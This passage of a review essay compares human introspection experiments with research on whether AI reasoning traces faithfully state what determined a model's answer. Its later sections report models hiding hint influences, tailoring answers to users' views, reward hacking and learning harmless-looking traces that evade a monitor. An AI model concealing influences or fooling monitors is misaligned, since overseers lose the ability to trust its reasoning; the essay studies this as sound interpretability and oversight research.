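In *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026), Hurlburt applies this point to anendophasia, the absence of inner speech. A description has fidelity if it matches what the person experienced. A measure has validity if it relates to other things as a theory predicts, for example, if people with low scores for inner speech make more mistakes when judging rhymes. A questionnaire can have validity without fidelity. If everyone reported twice as much inner speech as they had, their scores would still be in the right order and could predict who is good at judging rhymes.

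Hurlburt criticizes Nedergaard and Lupyan for testing validity and then drawing a conclusion about what people experience. But he also disagrees with Lind, who doubts that anyone has shown that people without inner speech exist. Hurlburt suggests that people with no inner speech, or almost none, exist and are probably common, but that it may be impossible in practice to tell "none" from "almost none". Someone who has inner speech 5% of the time would have a 36% chance of reporting none in 20 beeper prompts.

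Critics also question the accuracy of the sampled reports. Trying to observe one's own experience may change it, and an interviewer who keeps asking for details may lead people to construct an experience instead of recalling one. Hurlburt and his colleagues conceded in 2017 that scientists have no well-developed way to check a description of someone's private experience.

Brain scans provide a partial check. In 2016 the same researchers sounded beeps while five trained participants lay in a scanner. An area that processes sound was more active when participants reported speaking silently of their own accord, and less active when they silently repeated words on instruction. If the reports had been guesses, they should not have matched any change in brain activity. But the study had only five participants, and a scan like this cannot confirm which words someone said.

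Even a perfect description of an experience might not reveal what caused a judgement. Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2017), in *Response*, stress that the experience they study is not a mental process. For example, Abigail could say that she was wondering about the truck, but that would not explain what made her wonder.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

Someone who makes a choice once can't observe what they would have chosen under different conditions. Researchers can find out what influences a choice by changing one condition for some people and comparing them with the rest. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used experiments like this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* to check people's explanations of their own responses.

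In one study, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. They tended to choose the pair on the right. When the researchers asked whether its position might have influenced them, nearly everyone said no. The table shows this result and four others.

| What might have influenced people | People in the study | Measured effect | What people said |
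|---|---|---|---|
| Position of identical stockings | 52 | The pair on the far right was almost four times as popular as the pair on the far left | Nobody mentioned position |
| Word pairs learned earlier | 81 | Certain answers became twice as common (20% instead of 10%) | Almost nobody mentioned the word pairs |
| A description of a messy crib in a story | 152 | None detected | 86% of those who read it said it added to the story's emotional impact |
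| Noise during a film | 90, including the group below | None detected | 55% of those who heard it said it lowered at least one of their ratings |
| A blurred picture during the same film | 90, including the group above | None detected | 27% of those who saw it said it lowered at least one of their ratings |

In the word study, students memorised pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. Learning that pair made them more likely to say "Tide". They still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers in other ways, for example by saying that their mothers used Tide. Students who had not learned the relevant pairs gave such answers half as often, so these explanations could be true for about half of the students who gave those answers after learning the pairs. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students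 agreed that these had probably influenced them. But for some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the number who did was more than twice the researchers' estimate of how many had been influenced.

People can also reverse cause and effect when they explain their own judgements. In one study, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, while most of those who saw the warm version found them attractive. The students who saw the cold version denied that disliking the teacher had affected these judgements, and said that these traits had made them dislike him.

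Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their responses by applying general ideas about what affects people, not by observing their own minds. Their best evidence comes from an experiment using a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the scene without its description of the messy crib, then predicted how the description would have affected them. Their predictions were very close to the effect reported by students who had read it, and both groups were wrong. This theory also explains why people are often right. Someone who jumps at a loud bang will correctly say that the bang startled them, and anyone watching would give the same explanation.

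Nisbett and Wilson also describe a problem-solving experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together in several ways. The hardest way was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging, as if by accident. They typically had the idea within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even when he pressed them. One of them, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. For some people, Maier first twirled a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless, and then gave the real hint. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not. Researchers now test AI reasoning traces in a similar way, by adding a hint and checking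 whether the trace mentions it.

These experiments show that people can give a plausible reason for an answer while leaving out something that changed it. They don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson chose many of the situations because they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may also have suspected that position mattered but not said so because they didn't want to look silly.

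### Explaining a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups, so they could not tell which shoppers would have chosen the right-hand stockings anyway. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) note that psychologists cited Nisbett and Wilson's work very often, but nobody had continued it. To continue it, they had developed a method that can show that a particular person's explanation is false.

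In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Counting everyone who later said they had suspected something brought the total to no more than 26%. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to look at the faces, but not when the faces looked very different. Of those who missed every swap, 84% believed they would notice if someone tried this on them.

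Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found that people explained choices they had not made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as choices they had made. Some people mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had, which could not have been why they chose the other face. Others gave explanations that fitted only their original choice, as when someone praised a woman's smile although the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. So people sometimes remembered a real reason even when they did not notice the swap.

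Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people normally make up reasons for their choices, because people in their experiment explained choices they hadn't made much as they explained their real ones. The similarity does not show this, since a true explanation can sound just like a false one. It does mean that a listener can't rely on detail or confidence to tell them apart. The experiment also misled people by handing them the photo they had rejected, and someone who believes they chose the face in their hand will naturally look at it for reasons.

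They may also not have cared much which face they chose, which could explain why they missed the swaps. But people make similar mistakes about things they taste and smell. When the same research group later swapped samples of jam and tea, people noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

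### Saying thoughts aloud

In these experiments, people explained their responses after giving them. In the 1980s, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that researchers can learn more by having people think aloud, which means saying whatever is already going through their minds as they work, without trying to describe or explain it.

Suppose a woman works out 17 × 6 aloud. If she says "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two", she has probably split 17 into 10 and 7. If she says "a hundred and twenty, minus eighteen", she has probably multiplied 20 by 6 and subtracted 3 × 6. She has to keep these numbers in mind anyway, so saying them adds little work. A researcher can also compare her words with her mistakes. If she says "sixty, forty-eight" and answers 108, the forty-eight explains her wrong answer.

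Someone multiplying in her head can't report how she remembered that six sevens are forty-two, because only the answer comes to mind. If a researcher asks why she split a number into parts, she has to stop and think of a reason, which may change how she does the next calculation.

Ericsson and Simon's view is closer to Nisbett and Wilson's than it first appears. Nisbett and Wilson also say that people can't observe how they remember something, such as their mother's maiden name. They acknowledge that they did not test people who had learned to observe their own thinking or who reported on it as it happened. Their stronger claim is that even correct reports about complex thinking come from general ideas about what affects people. This seems wrong for someone who does a sum aloud, because an onlooker can tell from her words which of the two methods she is using but could not tell from the problem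 alone.

Thinking aloud is less useful as evidence of how people think if it changes how they solve problems. In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total, to see whether it does. People who thought aloud did about as well as people who worked silently (the correlation with performance was −0.03). People who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than people who worked silently, which suggests that describing or explaining changed how they worked. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

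This is good evidence that thinking aloud usually has little effect on people's performance, but it does not show that they mention everything that matters. They could solve a problem just as well without mentioning an important step in their reasoning.

### Solutions that come suddenly

Thinking aloud may do more harm when people can't put an important step into words. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, tested this with insight problems, on which people tend to get stuck until the answer suddenly comes. In a well-known example, a father dies in a car accident and his injured son is in the emergency room, where the doctor says, "This child is my son!" The doctor is the boy's mother. People who assume the doctor is a man can't reach the answer from that assumption.

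In the first experiment, students worked on each problem for two minutes and then stopped for 90 seconds. Some wrote down how they had been trying to solve it, while others did a crossword. The writers solved 36% of the problems and the others 46%, even though writing gave the writers more time to think about each problem. A second experiment found a similar gap. In that experiment, students who worked without interruption did at least as well as those who did the crossword, which showed that the crossword had not simply helped people by giving them a break.

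These students had to look back and describe their strategies, which Ericsson and Simon would expect to cause trouble. Schooler and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments in which students thought aloud as Ericsson and Simon recommend. These experiments also included ordinary problems that people can solve step by step. In the last experiment, thinking aloud lowered success on insight problems by 35 percentage points and on ordinary problems by less than 2 points.

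Schooler and colleagues suggest that talking interferes with insight because it keeps people's attention on ideas they can easily express, so they miss other ideas that are starting to come to mind. If people reached these insights through silent sentences, saying the sentences aloud should do little harm. The interference therefore supports the view that some problem-solving takes place without words. The results for ordinary problems are harder to interpret, because people may solve them in words or in some other form that they can easily put into words.

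However, talking probably does less harm on insight problems in general. The last two experiments used only three insight problems, which the researchers chose because talking seemed to do the most harm on them in earlier experiments. Later researchers found no harm with puzzles about water lilies, socks and coins.

The type of problem may matter less than how people approach it. In the last experiment, some students received a hint that they might need a new approach if they got stuck. Among these students, thinking aloud also lowered success on ordinary problems, by 29 percentage points. Schooler and colleagues suggest that the hint made students search their memories for something they had missed, even when they could have solved the problem step by step.

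Spoken reports are therefore most informative when people give them during a task, say only what they are already attending to and don't have to explain it. The people who received the wrong photograph were giving reasons for a choice they had made earlier, so their explanations are a poor guide to how accurately people can think aloud. Descriptive experience sampling falls between the two, because interviewers don't ask people to explain their thoughts but do ask about moments that have passed, and may press for details that people hadn't noticed.

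A report given under good conditions can still leave out a cause the person never noticed. If the shoppers had thought aloud as they compared the stockings, one might have truthfully said that the last pair felt softer. Nisbett and Wilson would still have needed to compare many shoppers' choices to discover that position mattered.

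## Whether AI reasoning traces state what determined the answer

Developers train many current AI language models to write a reasoning trace before the final answer. Because the trace is in ordinary language, people often read it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used an AI model to classify 1,000 research papers on such traces. About 22% of the papers, including 14 of the 35 on medicine, depended on the trace being an accurate account of the model's computation.

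Experiments show that a reasoning trace can leave out what changed the answer. How often this happens is less clear, because the results depend on the model, what influenced it, and what researchers count as mentioning the influence.

### Four conditions for a faithful trace

Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It doesn't have to record every internal calculation, since a simplified account can still be right about the causes. They set out four conditions. Their problem about a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm can illustrate these. A model asked for the perimeter might write that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm and the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

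*Causal relevance* means that the written steps affect the answer. Researchers check this by cutting or altering traces. If someone changed the trace to say that the third side is not 13 cm and the model still answered 30 cm, that step would be irrelevant.

*Causal dependence* means that the answer comes from the written reasoning. Suppose the prompt includes the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model might copy the 32 into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning the hint. In the trace, the answer would look like the result of addition, although it came from the hint.

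*Completeness* means that the trace includes every critical cause. The trace with the copied 32 fails this condition too, because it leaves out the hint. But a trace can be incomplete even if everything in it is true. For example, if a model both calculated the perimeter and remembered it from a textbook, a trace that showed only the calculation would omit one of the causes.

*Soundness* means that the steps follow the usual standards of good reasoning, such as logic. A trace that works out the third side as 16 cm and then adds 13 cm is unsound. Barez and colleagues say that all four conditions are necessary, but also that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly. The second statement seems right, because if a model added 5, 12 and 13 incorrectly and wrote down that mistake, its trace would faithfully record bad reasoning.

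### How a hint test works

In a hint test, researchers supply an influence on the answer themselves, much as Maier did when he set the cord swinging.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. Young kept only the cases where the model switched to the hinted option, and counted how many of the reasoning traces in those cases acknowledged the hint.

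Suppose a hint switches 40 of 100 answers to the hinted option, and the traces for 30 of those 40 mention the hint. The faithfulness rate is 75%. The rate excludes the other 60 questions because nothing suggests that the hint affected them. It may be inaccurate because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. If a few of the 40 answers changed by chance, there was no influence for their traces to mention.

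In one hint, Young told the model that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer was right, and in another, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In other hints, Young put the answer in tags that looked like metadata for the question, told the model that the automatic grader would mark it correct, or told the model that someone had taken it from the answer key without permission.

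### Results for recent models

In Young's study, the hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in about 70% of these cases. The table shows results for seven of the models under two methods of judging the traces.

| Model | Faithful according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful according to keywords and a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
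| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |
| All 12 models | 70% | 83% |

The two methods disagree so much partly because they count different things. The keyword method accepted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor said", and the panel judged only the traces without one. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether a trace's reasoning depended on the hint. For the professor hint, the keyword method gave a rate of 97% and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 54%. Most traces seem to have mentioned the professor, but many then seem to have argued for the answer as if the professor's opinion had made no difference.

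The kind of hint also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that traces acknowledged the stolen answer key 79% of the time but the earlier conversation only 36%. Young suggests that models disclose rule-breaking more readily than social pressure. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers that found a larger contrast with logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 95% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Model size mattered much less. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think are the same size, but their acknowledgment rates differ by 25 percentage points.

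People who see only the final answer learn less than those who read the trace. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 88% of the traces but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but a final answer may be too short to repeat much of the trace.

#### Preferences found in emails and notes

Influences in everyday use are often less obvious than a professor's opinion. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces disclose that a model has fitted its answer to a user's views. They used 15 open-weight models, including large 2026 models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees.

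The researchers gave each model information about the user's views, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a program that fetches emails. Sometimes this information was a summary of the views, and sometimes it was raw emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer them. When an answer agreed with the user's views, another AI model judged whether the trace included a decision to fit the answer to those views.

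In all 15 models, this decision appeared in the traces less often when the information came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. It also appeared less often when the model had to infer the user's views. The gap between tool and message ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B.

If a model rarely follows the user's views, it matters less that few of its traces state the decision to do so. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of all answers that agreed with the user without the trace stating the decision. For example, if 50% of answers agree and 40% of those answers have traces that don't state the decision, the share is 20%. This share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher with tools than with messages.

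Some of this agreement may be coincidence. Each topic had two sides, and the researchers tested information favoring each side equally often, so a model that ignored the information but still took a side could agree with it about half the time. The actual rates were between 43% and 58%. To reduce coincidental agreement, the researchers included only cases where the same model had taken no firm position without the information. But if information from tools influenced answers less than messages did, more of the agreement with it would be coincidental, and there would be fewer decisions to record in the traces. The gap between tool and message may therefore overstate how much is missing from the traces.

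Simple instructions did not reliably help. When the researchers told models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap in undisclosed agreement narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed agreement with the user's message became more common. Telling models that a system would monitor their reasoning had small, mixed effects.

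Both Young's study and this one used open-weight models, so the figures may not apply to the leading closed ones.

### Earlier models and the problem of comparing rates

Traces from older models hardly ever mentioned such influences. In 2023 Turpin and others gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct answer to every example question was in the same position. The models often chose that position for a new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Barez and colleagues report that the traces never mentioned position, just as none of the shoppers mentioned it when explaining their choice of stockings. Instead, the traces gave detailed arguments for wrong answers. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that in 1,040 examples of biased reasoning, read by hand, the traces almost never mentioned most of the biases.

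Models trained to reason at length mention hints more often. In a study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had not had this training. But in 2025 Chen and others tested six kinds of hint and found lower rates, about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young used the same six kinds of hint and got 75% for DeepSeek-R1. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: the newer hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have accepted a wider range of acknowledgements. Since one model can score 39% or 75%, a faithfulness rate means little without the details of the test. The higher rates in newer studies are not good evidence that traces have become more faithful.

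Chen and others also studied reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to produce whatever earns a reward. When this training taught models to earn rewards by exploiting hints, fewer than 2% of their traces mentioned doing so. One might expect this if the reward depends only on the final answer, because disclosing the hint would then earn the model no extra reward.

### Contradictory answers and silent corrections

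Hint tests show that traces can omit an influence researchers added. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for similar omissions without hints. They gave 15 models pairs of questions in which the correct answer to one was yes and to the other was no.

One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these attempts, the trace included the argument that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Each argument sounds reasonable on its own, but the model did not apply the same standard to both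 questions.

The researchers asked each question ten times. They called a pair unfaithful if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other, and its mistakes fit a general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that type. By this standard, 13% of the 4,834 pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, compared with two pairs (0.04%) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

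That tiny figure is compatible with the low rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Chen's hint test. Hint tests count only answers that a hint changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, and most pairs may have involved no bias for a trace to disclose.

The researchers suggest that the models leaned towards an answer and then produced arguments for it. Another possible explanation is that a question's wording affects which facts a model recalls, such as a film's release date. Differences in recall cannot explain every case, because in about 18% of the unfaithful pairs for a typical model, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. The researchers could also partly detect the lean in a model's internal activity before the model began its trace, though they describe this evidence as preliminary.

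A trace may also give the right answer with an argument that doesn't support it. In one competition problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had to find every positive whole number *n* for which 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. It tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every *n* above 1, though the trace contains no such examination, and correctly answered that only *n* = 1 works. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. The answer may have come from a guess or from memory, but the trace makes it look proved.

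Barez and colleagues describe a related problem called silent error correction, in which a trace contains a mistake that doesn't affect the answer. In their example, a model calculates a triangle's third side as 16 cm but later adds 13 cm without noting the change. Using 16 cm would give a perimeter of 33 cm, so if the model answers 30 cm, something not shown in the trace must have contributed. A careful reader can spot such a slip without looking inside the model.

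It is unclear how often this happens. Barez and colleagues cite Arcuschin's paper as evidence, but an appendix to Arcuschin's paper reports largely negative results. The only cases it describes probably arose because the models had seen the problems in training. If a model remembered an answer, its trace would still have left out a cause of that answer, but these cases don't show that models silently redo their calculations.

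### How a model added 36 and 59

All these tests infer a hidden cause from a model's outputs. Researchers can sometimes check the inference by examining the model's internal activity. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this while Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They looked for patterns of internal activity, called features, that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They also traced how some features influenced others.

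The model calculated the sum in two ways at once. One set of features estimated its size by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. Another set found the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. To check that such features affect what the model writes, the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9 in a related task. The last digit of the model's prediction changed from 5 to 8, as expected, because 9 plus 9 is 18.

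When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but it does not match what the researchers found inside the model. Lindsey and others point out that models learn to explain sums by imitating explanations in their training text, and learn to do sums through a separate process, so a model's explanation may not match how it did the sum.

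The researchers had asked for a one-word answer, so the model wrote no trace before "95" and gave this explanation afterwards. Barez and colleagues discuss the case as an example of an unfaithful chain of thought, but it shows only that a model can misdescribe an earlier calculation when asked about it, as people sometimes misdescribe their reasons for a choice.

In another example from the same research, which does involve a trace, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It could not work this out directly, and the prompt said the user had got 4. The trace gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. But the internal features showed that the model had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the trace changed to reach the new one.

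In an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the features showed that the model did find the root, and a wrong suggestion did not change its final answer. The same model can therefore write a faithful trace for one problem and an unfaithful one for another. The researchers chose examples where their method worked, so these cases do not show how common either kind of trace is.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes a trace unfaithful

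Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests exaggerate the problem. A model performs many calculations in parallel, as the addition example shows, so turning them into a single sequence of text inevitably leaves things out. In their view, a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete but still accurate about the rest of the reasoning.

In hint tests on three fairly small models, at least 80% of the traces failed. Many of the failing traces, more than half for some models, then passed other tests, which check whether the answer changes when the trace is removed or the model is made to unlearn one of its steps. This is evidence that the traces affected the answers, but it does not show that they disclosed what had shaped them.

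Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. They reasoned that if a trace omits the hint only because it is selective, some of the other traces should mention it. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. With less conspicuous hints, such as black squares marking an answer, extra attempts made little difference in these small models.

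The 90% figure can arise even if someone who reads a single trace will usually see no mention of the hint. If each trace has only a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that all 16 omit it is 0.87^16, or about 11%, so at least one will mention it about 89% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were random, they should have increased for every kind of hint. But if traces hardly ever mention the black squares, 16 attempts will rarely produce a mention.

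Their method of detecting mentions was also weak. They used an AI model as a judge, and only 36% of the traces it flagged as mentioning the hint actually did, while it found only 31% of the true mentions. Repeated sampling makes false alarms a bigger problem, because one among 16 traces is enough to count as a success. The researchers reran the tests that alter the trace or the model, using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions, but this check does not fix the results from repeated sampling.

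Their strongest evidence comes from separating a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. The following numbers are invented.

| Question | Trace | Chance of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 35% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint, but not mentioning it | 40% |

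Adding the hint while keeping the original trace raises the chance of the hinted answer by 25 percentage points, which is the direct effect. The indirect effect is 30 points, shown in the last row, where the model can't see the hint but is given a trace written under its influence. Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect with the professor hint in all three small models. They also found one in several tests of two larger models, though some other hints had the opposite effect in one of those models.

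So a trace can help produce an answer without mentioning the hint that shaped it. Its role in producing the answer counts against the view that such traces only justify an answer the model has already settled on, but it does not make the traces complete. Someone could follow every step of a one-sided argument for the professor's answer and never learn that the argument took that side because of the professor's opinion. If a faithful trace must state what determined the answer, omitting the influence that changed it is a serious failure, even if every written step affected the answer.

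### What an incomplete trace can still reveal

A trace may be useful even if it leaves out something important. Barez and colleagues consider a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, but explains it using textbook medicine. The explanation could help a doctor check the diagnosis, but it would not show that the model is copying, and copying might produce a wrong diagnosis for an unusual patient.

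Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are better for finding reasons to distrust an answer than for confirming that it is correct. If a model writes that it checked every case but checked only one, readers have good reason to doubt its conclusion. But the model may have copied its answer from a hint even when the trace contains no visible mistakes.

Traces can also help people detect misconduct. Barez and colleagues describe research by Baker and others in which traces showed that AI agents were exploiting flaws in how their work was scored. Even an incomplete trace can serve this purpose, as long as the misconduct appears in it.

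Reading the reasoning trace can help a monitor only slightly, however. Gema and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read conversations and score how far each answer had been fitted to the user's views. Without the trace, it scored a conversation where the answer followed those views above one where it did not 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure varied with where the information about the user's views appeared and how explicit it was. Adding the trace raised it by only one or two percentage points when the information was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained two to three points in every condition.

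Training can also make traces less informative. When Baker and others rewarded models for traces that passed a monitor's check, the models learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to misbehave.

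## Whether AI models need the steps they write down

A reasoning trace can help an AI model reach an answer even if it leaves out something that changed that answer. A model cannot solve some problems without writing down steps. Whether it needs to write them depends on how hard the problem is and how much the model can work out before it writes each word.

### How writing adds steps to a computation

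Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which handle text in tokens (words or parts of words). To choose the next token, a transformer passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, one after another. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but a later layer's results can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes a token, which it then reads along with the rest of the text.

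Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the second. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 5 and 4, then 4 and 1, and finally 3 and 5. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap will write 5, 5, 4, 1, 1. Each position depends only on the previous one and the latest swap, so a thousand swaps would take longer, but no single step would be harder.

A model that has to answer at once must process all the swaps in one pass through its layers. It can merge neighbouring swaps, since any two in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups. If each layer merges pairs, 8 swaps take 3 layers, 1,000 take about 10 and a million take about 20. The number of layers needed keeps growing with the number of swaps, but the model has only a fixed number. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes this shell game as an example of the hardest kind of tracking problem.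 If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve such problems at every length without writing down intermediate steps.

Experiments fit this account. *Statler* (2023) showed that GPT-3 did better at a three-cup game when it updated a written record after every swap. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers to combine long series of rearrangements. The models needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but needed many more or failed when they didn't. In *Ceiling of a Task*, Fan and Xiao (2026) found that small models trained to write their steps solved problems of this type at every length, and fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps. Without their reasoning traces, open-weight reasoning models also did no better than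 a simple baseline.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows which problems benefit from written steps. The result depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the question, *n*.

| Written steps | What a transformer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems that it can split into parts and do side by side | Telling whether a list of numbers has an even total |
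| About log *n* | At most slightly more | None known |
| About *n* | Keep track of anything with a fixed number of possible states | Following the ball under the cups |
| About *n*² | Some searches through a network | Telling whether a route exists through one-way streets |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of *n* | Solving a system of linear equations |

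For a question of 1,000 tokens, log *n* is only about 10, so a few written steps add little. The table describes what a transformer could do with ideal internal settings, which training may never find. It also applies to questions that grow without limit, so we can't use it to predict how long a question must be before a particular model fails.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated an upper limit on the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that Google's Gemma 3 models can perform between one token and the next. The limit was 4,490 operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. One step of reasoning presumably takes many such operations, but these limits could still allow a good deal of unwritten reasoning. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026)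 points out that models can also avoid some serial work by looking things up in everything that came before.

### Cutting traces short and adding mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut short or altered an Anthropic model's written reasoning on eight multiple-choice tests to see whether its answers changed. In one algebra problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model continued from the mistake and got 6%. That was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67%.

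The model depended on its trace much more on some tests than on others. The full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra test, but less than 10% of the time on two sets of school science questions. The model got 96% of the easier science questions right with or without a trace, so the trace made little difference there. The model could also depend on its trace without benefiting much from it. On a test of logical reasoning, the trace often changed the answer, but accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

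Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tests, writing a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. Both models depended on their traces less for easy sums than for hard ones. Whether a model needs a trace therefore seems to depend on how difficult the task is for that model, and a more capable model may be able to skip steps that a weaker one has to write.

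Such tests are hard to interpret because cutting a trace short can mislead the model as well as remove information. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that a Gemini model solved 67% of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with no written reasoning, but only 17% when a tight limit cut its reasoning short. Researchers who compared only full and shortened traces would have overestimated how much the model needed to write.

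Adding mistakes can have the opposite problem. Traces often end by stating the answer, and *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that models mostly rely on that statement when they read a finished trace. Suppose a trace for the cup game ends "5, 5, 4, 1, 1, so the ball is in position 1". If someone changes the 4 to a 2 afterwards, the model may still answer 1. That wouldn't show that the model never needed the 4, because it used the 4 to write the next number.

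### When a model settles on its answer

Newer studies look for the point in a model's written reasoning where its answer is settled. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to find this point in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped each model partway and made it answer, trained a small program called a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity, and had another AI model look for an answer in the text written so far.

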